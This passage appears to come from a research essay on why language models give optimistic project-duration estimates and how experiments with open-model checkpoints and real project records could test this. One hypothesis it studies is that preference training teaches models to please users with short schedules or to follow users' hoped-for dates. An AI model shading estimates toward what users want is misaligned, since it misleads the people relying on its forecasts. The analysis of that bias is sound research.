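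Post-training can therefore raise or lower discrimination as well as leniency. It seems to have changed neither in Qwen3.5-35B, the only model that Ho and colleagues compared before and after tuning. With the ordinary prompt, its d′ was 0.56 before and 0.59 after, and its c was −1.16 before and −1.17 after.

For schedules, discrimination would mean giving longer estimates to the projects that turn out to take longer. A model with good discrimination and a uniform bias would be easy to correct, because its user could multiply every estimate by the same number. If the model can't tell a clinic that faces a long wait from one that doesn't, multiplying will make some estimates too long and leave others too short.

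### Errors by subject

If gaps in knowledge cause the false approvals, such approvals should be more common in some research areas than in others. Ho and colleagues found large differences between areas. Averaged over models, the approval rate for weak proposals ranged from 49.6% in applications to neuroscience and cognitive science to 88.8% in applications to images, sound and language. It was 57.5% in optimisation, 64.1% in learning theory and 85.2% in machine learning for the sciences. The rate varied less by year, from 67.2% to 79.6%.

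These differences are hard to interpret. An area needed only 11 proposals to be included, so chance may explain some of the extremes. The breakdown also covers only weak proposals, and we can't calculate d′ and c for each area without the matching rates for strong ones. The models may have used a lower standard for applied work, or its flaws may have been harder to see.

Forecasting accuracy also varies by subject. According to *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had larger calibration errors on entertainment and technology. But calibration error doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

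Cho and Koshiyama kept the direction of the error and divided the variation in Skew among its possible sources. In 767 pairs of answers from their 16 main models, differences between models accounted for 35.3% of the variation, differences between scenarios for 24.2%, and differences between the six subject areas for 3.7%. The remaining 36.8% was unexplained. An appendix gives somewhat different figures for 804 pairs (38.6% for models, 20.0% for scenarios and 1.4% for subject areas), but the three sources rank in the same order.

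This is evidence that missing knowledge is not the only cause. Developers train their models on overlapping text, so if missing records caused the bias, most models should go wrong on the same subjects, and the subject should account for much more than 3.7%. But the large share that differences between models account for does not show that preference training is responsible, since models differ in other ways too.

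This is a weak test of friction, because Cho and Koshiyama did not choose the areas for their differences in friction. Public policy includes converting buses to rail, which takes years of approvals and construction, but also urban gardens. Projects at work include delivering a report to a client and preparing a presentation. The health scenarios are about habits such as exercise and sleep. If friction varies mostly within these areas, its effect would appear in the 24.2% for scenarios. An effect that raised Skew in some models and lowered it in others would appear in the unexplained part.

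These shares show how much the bias differs between models and subjects, but not how much of it is common to all of them. If the shift were perfectly uniform, with every model having a Skew of +8 on every scenario, there would be no variation to divide.

The scores for individual areas give mixed support to the knowledge explanation. Across the six models with a breakdown, the average Skew is +7.6 for projects at work, +3.8 for public policy and +2.1 for study. If long waits produced a high Skew, policy should be near the top. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that study scenarios score lowest because training text makes it easier to estimate base rates for exams and admissions. These scenarios did have the Skew closest to zero in four of the six models, and the second closest in the other two. The suggestion is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by counting the relevant records.

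### Comparing publication bias with model error

Lee proposes a more direct test: checking across several areas of medicine whether models make larger errors where publication bias is stronger. Researchers would measure the bias in each area as the gap between the share of published studies with positive results and the true success rate from trial registries. Lee argues that a positive correlation would be evidence of a direct causal link.

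Publication bias and a model's forecasting error could be correlated across research areas even if the model has learned nothing about any of them. Suppose 80% of published results are positive in each of three areas, but the true success rates are 30%, 50% and 70%. Publication bias is then 50, 30 and 10 percentage points. A model that forecasts 60% every time has errors of +30, +10 and −10 points. The correlation is perfect because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the same true success rate from a fixed number.

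A better test would compare areas with similar true success rates but different published success rates. If a model's forecasts rise with the published rate, it has probably learned from the filtered record. The comparison would need many areas, because with ten, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

This might also be tested in machine learning. Lee cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons. Machine learning for the sciences also has one of the highest false-approval rates in the breakdown by Ho and colleagues, as expected from Lee's argument. But reinforcement learning has almost the same rate, 84.6%, and a fair test would require measuring publication bias in every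 area.

### A regression for schedules

For durations, a regression can separate a uniform shift from an error that grows with waiting. Suppose A is the actual duration of a project, E is the model's estimate, and w is the share of the time that projects of this kind usually spend waiting. If a model estimates the work correctly but leaves out all the waiting, then E = (1 − w) × A, and taking logarithms gives

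ln A = ln E − ln(1 − w)

This suggests fitting the equation

ln A = a + b × ln E + g × W + error, where W = −ln(1 − w)

A model that leaves out all waiting has a = 0, b = 1 and g = 1. One that shortens every estimate to 70% of the true time has a = ln(1/0.7) = 0.36, b = 1 and g = 0. The table gives hypothetical estimates, in months, for three projects.

| Project | Actual time | Share waiting | Every estimate shortened to 70% | Waiting left out | Both errors |
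|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Small shop | 6 | 1/3 | 4.2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Clinic | 12 | 2/3 | 8.4 | 4 | 2.8 |

Either error alone would produce nearly the same estimates for the shop, so a test that used only projects like it couldn't distinguish the two errors, but a test that included the handbook and the clinic could.

The coefficient b shows whether the error changes with the length of the estimate. If b is 1, the constant a describes a single factor that applies to all projects. For models' estimates of their own running times, which were mostly too long, a would be negative. But the factor was not constant for these estimates, since Garikaparthi found errors of five to ten times in multi-step tasks, compared with four to seven times in the main test.

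The regression predicts the actual time from the estimate because predicting estimates from actual times would make a forecaster who sensibly stays near typical values look biased. In the equation above, a forecaster who uses the available information well has a b of 1.

The share of waiting has to come from other projects of the same kind. If researchers measured it on the projects in the test, an unexpected six-month queue would increase both A and w, and g would be positive even for an unbiased model.

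Projects with long waits also tend to be larger, so the effect of size could be mistaken for the effect of waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had a similar problem when they asked agents to work for a set time. For Fable 5.1, the slope of log running time on log requested time was 0.59 across all tasks but 0.24 within the same task, because the longer requests were mostly made on tasks that took longer anyway. To separate the two effects in schedules, researchers could compare projects that need the same work but have different waits, such as two clinics of which only one needs building regulations approval.

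A hundred projects might be enough. If the unexplained part of ln A has a standard deviation of 0.5, and W has a standard deviation of 0.4 and is unrelated to ln E, the 95% interval for g would be about ±0.25, which is narrow enough to easily distinguish a model that leaves out all waiting from one that leaves out none.

The regression can also help separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge. Researchers could group kinds of projects by whether many or few records of their actual duration are public, and estimate g for each group. If the model lacks knowledge, g should be large where records are scarce and close to zero where they are plentiful. If it has the knowledge but omits waits because plans usually leave them out, g should be large in both groups.

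No published study seems to have fitted such an equation to projects that people carry out. Most comparisons with recorded human times use software tasks, which involve little waiting. W would therefore be close to zero throughout, and the data could not show whether g is 0 or 1.

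## An experiment that could separate the explanations

A set of completed projects, half of them mostly work and half mostly waiting, would fill that gap, and researchers could use the same projects for the other comparisons. Each comparison alone leaves at least two explanations open, but combining them in one experiment would rule out more. A small group could run that experiment on an open model with released checkpoints.

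### Projects with planned and actual dates

About 400 projects would be enough. Calculating e requires only each project's start and actual finish. The originally planned duration is also useful, because a model that imitates human planners should give estimates close to it, even for projects that ran far over.

Clinical trials are a good source of projects with a lot of waiting, because recruiting patients and following them up takes much of the time. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov requires a trial's organisers to replace the estimated completion date with the actual one once the trial reaches it (*Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies*). The planned date then survives only in older versions of the record. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* describes a program called cthist that retrieves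 those versions, with the start and completion dates in each. A field described by the US National Institutes of Health labels a completion date as anticipated or actual.

American records of permits for large infrastructure projects include both dates. The US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2024) requires agencies to enter target and actual dates for the milestones of every environmental review or authorisation. Anyone can download the full dataset from the Permitting Dashboard's *All Projects* page. Open Data Network lists columns for the first planned date, the current target and the actual date. Researchers should use the first planned date, because agencies can revise a target, and comparing the actual date with a revised target would hide part of the delay. The dashboard's *Permitting Action Modification History* shows the original and current targets side by side. A wind farm is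 very different from a clinic, but its permits involve similar waits, such as the time before an agency accepts an application as complete.

City records vary more. New York's *Capital Projects Dashboard* has a row for each project in each reporting period and marks the completion date as a forecast or an actual date. A project may already have been under way when its first forecast entered the data, so that forecast isn't always the original plan. The San Francisco Planning Department records when each review period started and ended and compares the results with targets, but each target is an office-wide standard for a type of review, not a forecast for one project.

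Building permits seem to be a weaker source of planned dates. One city dataset listed by Open Data Network gives the dates of permit application, issue and expiry, and of project completion. The expiry date is a legal limit, so it can't serve as a planned completion date. The time from application to issue is a rough measure of waiting because it comes before most of the building work, but it includes time that applicants spent correcting their forms or paying fees.

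The half that is mostly work could come from software projects. Issue trackers such as Jira record when someone opened and closed a task, and some tasks have a due date. Researchers would also need the date work began, because a task can sit untouched for months after someone opens it. Public procurement notices are less promising. They often state how long a contract should last, but researchers would usually have to find the actual finish date in another record.

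### Thirty-six versions of each request

OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B are suitable because researchers can download a checkpoint from each main stage of their training. Running the experiment on both would show whether a result depends on one developer's methods. OLMo 3 also has the advantage that its pretraining text is public, whereas Tülu 3 starts from a Llama model whose pretraining text is not, as Yang and colleagues note.

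Every checkpoint would receive the same plain document, with a few completed projects as examples before the new one. Its final line would ask for the number of calendar months by which the project has an even chance of being finished. The researchers would vary three things:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Base model; after supervised fine-tuning; after preference training |
| User's wish | None; hopes for an early finish; hopes for a late finish |
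| Base rate | None; the model's own, which it gives first; true; false |

The hoped-for dates should correspond to 0.5 and 1.5 times the median duration of other projects of the same kind, because dates based on the project's own duration would reveal the answer. The true base rate should also leave out the project in question. The false rate would be half the true one for half the projects and double it for the rest. A smaller run with random dates and random durations would measure the effect of the numbers alone.

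The three factors give 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 versions. Each model would answer every version ten times for each of 400 projects, producing 144,000 answers. Since an answer can be a single number, a small group could probably generate them in a few days on one rented graphics processor. The researchers would take the median of each set of ten. The ten answers show how much the model's estimates vary, but they are evidence about only one project.

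The outcome measure is e, averaged over the projects at each checkpoint. To measure the effect of each factor, the researchers would fit

ln(estimate) = project + checkpoint + wish + rate + checkpoint × wish + checkpoint × rate + error

The project term accounts for everything that stays the same across the 36 versions, including the actual duration. The other terms measure how much each change lengthens or shortens the estimate. The two product terms show whether a wish or a base rate has a different effect after a stage of training.

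If e has a standard deviation of 0.6 across 400 independent projects, the 95% interval for its average is about ±0.06. But projects of the same kind tend to have similar errors. With 20 projects of each kind and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the interval widens to about ±0.10. Adding new kinds of project would therefore narrow the interval more than adding projects of the same kinds.

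### Predictions for each factor

In the table, "pleasing" means that preference training rewarded favourable estimates, "missing" means that the training text left out delays, and "unused" means that the model has information about delays but doesn't use it.

| Comparison | Pleasing | Missing | Unused | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with nothing added | Little optimism | Optimistic | Optimistic | Missing, unused |
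| Before and after preference training | Estimates become shorter | No consistent change | No consistent change | Missing, unused |
| Wish compared with a random date | Estimates follow the wish, unless the lean is general | No effect | No effect | Missing, unused; all three if the lean is general |
| Model's own rate first | Own rate accurate, estimate still somewhat short | Own rate too short, estimate hardly changes | Own rate accurate, estimate nearly corrected | Pleasing and unused, about the own rate |
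| True rate | Estimate moves toward it, perhaps not all the way | Estimate nearly corrected | Estimate nearly corrected | Missing, unused; roughly all three |
| False rate | Estimate follows it if the model defers to the user | Estimate follows it | Estimate moves part of the way | Pleasing, missing |
| Work compared with waiting | Similar errors | Larger errors where waits go unrecorded | Larger errors for waiting in general | Missing and unused, where waits go unrecorded |

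No single comparison can separate the three explanations in every case, so researchers have to look at combinations of results. If an optimistic base model gives an accurate base rate when asked, and then a much longer estimate, unused knowledge explains the optimism better than missing knowledge. If the base rate it gives is also too short, missing knowledge is more likely. The strongest evidence for a wish to please would be estimates that become shorter during preference training and start to follow the user's hopes at the same stage.

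The predictions assume that only one explanation is at work. Even a base model may shift its estimate toward a stated hope, because people do so in its training text, and a model may be optimistic because it copies planners. The planned dates help test for copying. If many projects were due to take 10 months but took 18, a base model that usually answers about 10 is probably writing what a planner would write.

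### A hypothetical result

Suppose a project took 18 months and the models gave these estimates before and after all post-training:

| Condition | Estimate in months | e |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9 | −0.69 |
| Tuned model | 8 | −0.81 |
| Tuned model, own base rate first | 15 | −0.18 |
| Tuned model, true base rate | 16 | −0.12 |

Post-training added little to the error, since ln(8/9) is −0.12, or about 15% of the tuned model's error. Asking for the model's own base rate lengthened the estimate by ln(15/8), or 0.63, which removed about 78% of the error. Using the true rate instead would have removed only another ln(16/15), or 0.06. Most of the correction therefore came from knowledge the model already had. If the same pattern appeared across several hundred projects, it would be good evidence that the model's estimates are optimistic because it doesn't use knowledge it has.

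The remaining error has two possible explanations. The tuned model's estimate of 16 months is 8/9 of the actual 18, the same factor that post-training contributed, so post-training may shorten every estimate by a ninth, with or without a base rate. The researchers would test this by giving the true rate to the base model. An answer of 18 months would support this explanation, and an answer of 16 would count against it. Alternatively, comparable projects may have taken a median of 16 months, in which case the tuned model repeated the rate and this project ran longer than most. Averaging over many projects would remove this kind of chance error.

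Results from the checkpoint between the two could change the conclusion about post-training. Suppose the model estimated 12 months after supervised fine-tuning, and 15 when it gave its own rate first. The benefit of asking for the model's own rate would have grown during preference training, from ln(15/12), or 0.22, to 0.63. That would mean the model had the knowledge all along, but preference training made it less likely to use it. The regression includes the product of checkpoint and rate to detect such a change in the benefit.

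### Ways the experiment could mislead

Base models may give answers that a program can't read, as happened with up to 89% of one model's answers in the benchmark by Cho and Koshiyama. Discarding these answers could bias the average if long estimates are harder to read, for example when written as "a year and a half". Suppose 60% of answers are readable, with an average e of −0.7, and the unreadable ones could average anything from −1.5 to 0. The true average then lies between −1.02 and −0.42, and the researchers should report that range.

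Reading the model's probabilities for each possible answer avoids most of the problem. When Yao and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions, the most probable letter matched the one the model then wrote at least 98.5% of the time, except for two base models. Durations are harder because a model can write the same duration in several ways, so the final line should end at the point where a whole number of months comes next.

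If a prompt's wording suits one checkpoint better than another, the difference in their estimates can look like an effect of training. In the test by Ho and colleagues, a strict prompt changed the base model's verdicts more than the tuned model's. Yao and colleagues used both a plain and a chat format, and two wordings of each sentence they added. Researchers running this experiment could write five wordings of the whole document and treat a difference between checkpoints as real only if most wordings produce it. If they choose the best wording for each checkpoint, they should choose by how well the resulting estimates rank the projects from short to long. Choosing the wording with the smallest average error would remove the bias they want to measure.

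The instruction from Cho and Koshiyama to rely only on the scenario would defeat the purpose of this experiment, because a model that followed it would leave out any wait missing from the description, even if that wait was part of its knowledge of the world.

A model could also repeat a project's planned duration from its training text instead of estimating how long the project will take. Using only projects that started and finished after the training text ends would avoid this, since the registered plans of projects that started earlier may be in that text. The researchers should remove names and registration numbers from the descriptions and ask each checkpoint separately for the planned date. For OLMo 3, they could also search the training text for the projects.

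Requiring recent projects favours short ones, because longer ones may not have finished by the time of the study. Suppose the training text ends 24 months before the study, and projects of one kind take a median of 18 months, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm of duration. Of the projects that started just after the text ended, about 72% would have finished, and their median duration would be 15 months. A model that correctly estimated 18 months would therefore appear too pessimistic, with an e of +0.18. The distortion would be greater for projects that started later.

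Researchers can avoid this by selecting projects by their start date and keeping the unfinished ones. If the model estimated 9 months for a project that is still running after 24, the exact e is unknown but must be below ln(9/24), or −0.98. Standard methods for survival data can use such limits. *Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment* takes a simpler approach with surgical trials. It includes only trials whose planned completion date has passed, and counts those still running as delayed and those that stopped as discontinued. *Assessment of Trends in the Design, Accrual, and Completion of Trials* calculates time to completion only for completed trials. That is reasonable for describing completed trials, but it would leave out the failures that matter here.

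Trials that stop early also have a completion date in the registry, so a trial planned for 24 months and abandoned after five would look like one that finished 19 months ahead of schedule. The researchers should use the registry's status field to identify these trials and analyse them as projects that never finished.

Finally, a model may take "estimate" to mean hours of work. In the final line, the researchers should therefore ask for calendar months between two named events, such as the first patient's enrolment and the last patient's final visit. Asking separately for hours of work would provide a check. If a model gives 640 hours and four months for a clinic, it has probably just divided the hours by 160 a month. It could have misread the question or left out the waits, so the researchers should also ask what the four months cover.

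### Preference training with real outcomes

The main experiment can show that estimates changed during preference training, but not that they changed because people like short schedules. For example, language models supplied or judged nearly all of OLMo 3's preference pairs. To test the effect of human judgements, researchers would have to do the preference training themselves.

Researchers could train three copies of one supervised fine-tuned checkpoint on the same pairs of schedules for completed projects. For one copy, human raters would choose between the schedules immediately. For another, they would choose after seeing when the project finished. For the third, the choices would be random, to show what training on schedules does by itself. If raters' tastes cause the optimism, the copy trained on immediate choices should give shorter estimates than the copy trained on random ones.

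The nearest published work with real outcomes uses probabilities and no raters. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, had two models with 14 billion parameters write two forecasts for each of 9,427 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, they marked the forecast closer to the outcome as the preferred one and trained the models with DPO. They also trained control versions with the preferences randomised. On 2,300 later questions, the average Brier score, where lower is better, was:

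| Model | Before training | Random preferences | Preferences based on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

The control makes this good evidence that the outcomes caused the improvement. It isn't evidence that training removed optimism, because many of the questions, such as whether a tennis player would reach a quarter-final, have no favourable answer. The models also received news summaries gathered two weeks before each answer became known, whereas a founder needs a schedule much earlier.

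The ranking method has a flaw that matters less for durations. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, the lower of any two forecasts will be closer to the outcome 70% of the time. A forecast of 5% therefore usually beats the correct forecast of 30%, so training pushes forecasts toward the extremes. Consistent with this, Phi-4 made more very accurate forecasts after training but also more very bad ones, and the share scoring above 0.5 rose from 7.26% to 8.87%.

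For schedules, the researchers could prefer the estimate whose logarithm is closer to that of the actual duration. The longer of two estimates then wins when the project takes longer than the square root of their product. Suppose clinics take a median of 12 months, again with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm. A 12-month estimate beats a 4-month estimate when the clinic takes more than 6.9 months, which happens 86% of the time. A 24-month estimate beats a 12-month estimate only when the clinic takes more than 17 months, which happens 24% of the time. This ranking therefore favours the median, which is the quantity the researchers ask for.

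Liang and colleagues come closer to using raters who know the outcome, although a language model did the judging during training and the outcomes were simulated. They later measured how much people benefited from shopping with the trained models. A purchase that missed the customer's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price. The average was −0.16 with the model trained on immediate judgements and 0.43 with the one trained on hindsight. No published study seems to have combined human raters with the actual finish dates of projects.

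Training a model on project outcomes could lengthen its estimates by weakening its wish to please, by teaching it how long projects take, or both. The researchers should therefore also test the model on kinds of project that were absent from the training. Knowing registration times for clinics would not help it much with software or road building, but a weaker habit of giving pleasing answers might lengthen its estimates for all of them. Longer estimates for the new kinds of project would still leave the cause uncertain, because the model could also have learned a general rule to add time.

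### Continued pretraining on records of delay

Researchers could test whether missing knowledge causes optimism by supplying that knowledge. They would continue pretraining one copy of a base model on reviews of completed projects, including late and abandoned ones. A second copy would train on the same amount of text about the same kinds of project, but this text would describe plans instead of outcomes. Both copies would then take the main experiment's tests of base rates.

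The closest work is a study of failed chemical reactions by Toniato and colleagues (2025), which Lee cites. Lee also cites *BaNEL* (2025), which improved a generative model using only failed attempts. Neither study measured whether the failures made a model less optimistic about projects. No published study seems to have tested this with records of delays.

The share of late projects in the records has to match the true share. In the earlier example, with 270 accounts of punctual projects and 231 of late ones, adding 399 accounts of late projects would lower the on-time share to the true 30%. Adding 1,000 would lower it to 18%, and a model that learned this text perfectly would be too pessimistic. The researchers could train copies of the model with several numbers of added late accounts, much as Lee proposes to vary the number of failure records in a prompt. If missing records cause the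 optimism, estimates should lengthen steadily as the share of late projects rises, and exceed the true durations when that share is too high.

The new text should contain reviews but no schedules, so that it adds facts about delays without teaching the model to write longer plans. If the model lacked those facts, its own base rate and its estimates should both increase for new projects of the same kinds. If it already had them, its own base rate should barely change, and its schedules would probably stay too short.

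The researchers could then repeat the original post-training on the new base model. This would be the most expensive step, but the post-training data and methods for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are public. If the estimates became short again during preference training while the model's base rates stayed accurate, better records alone would not correct the assistant's estimates.
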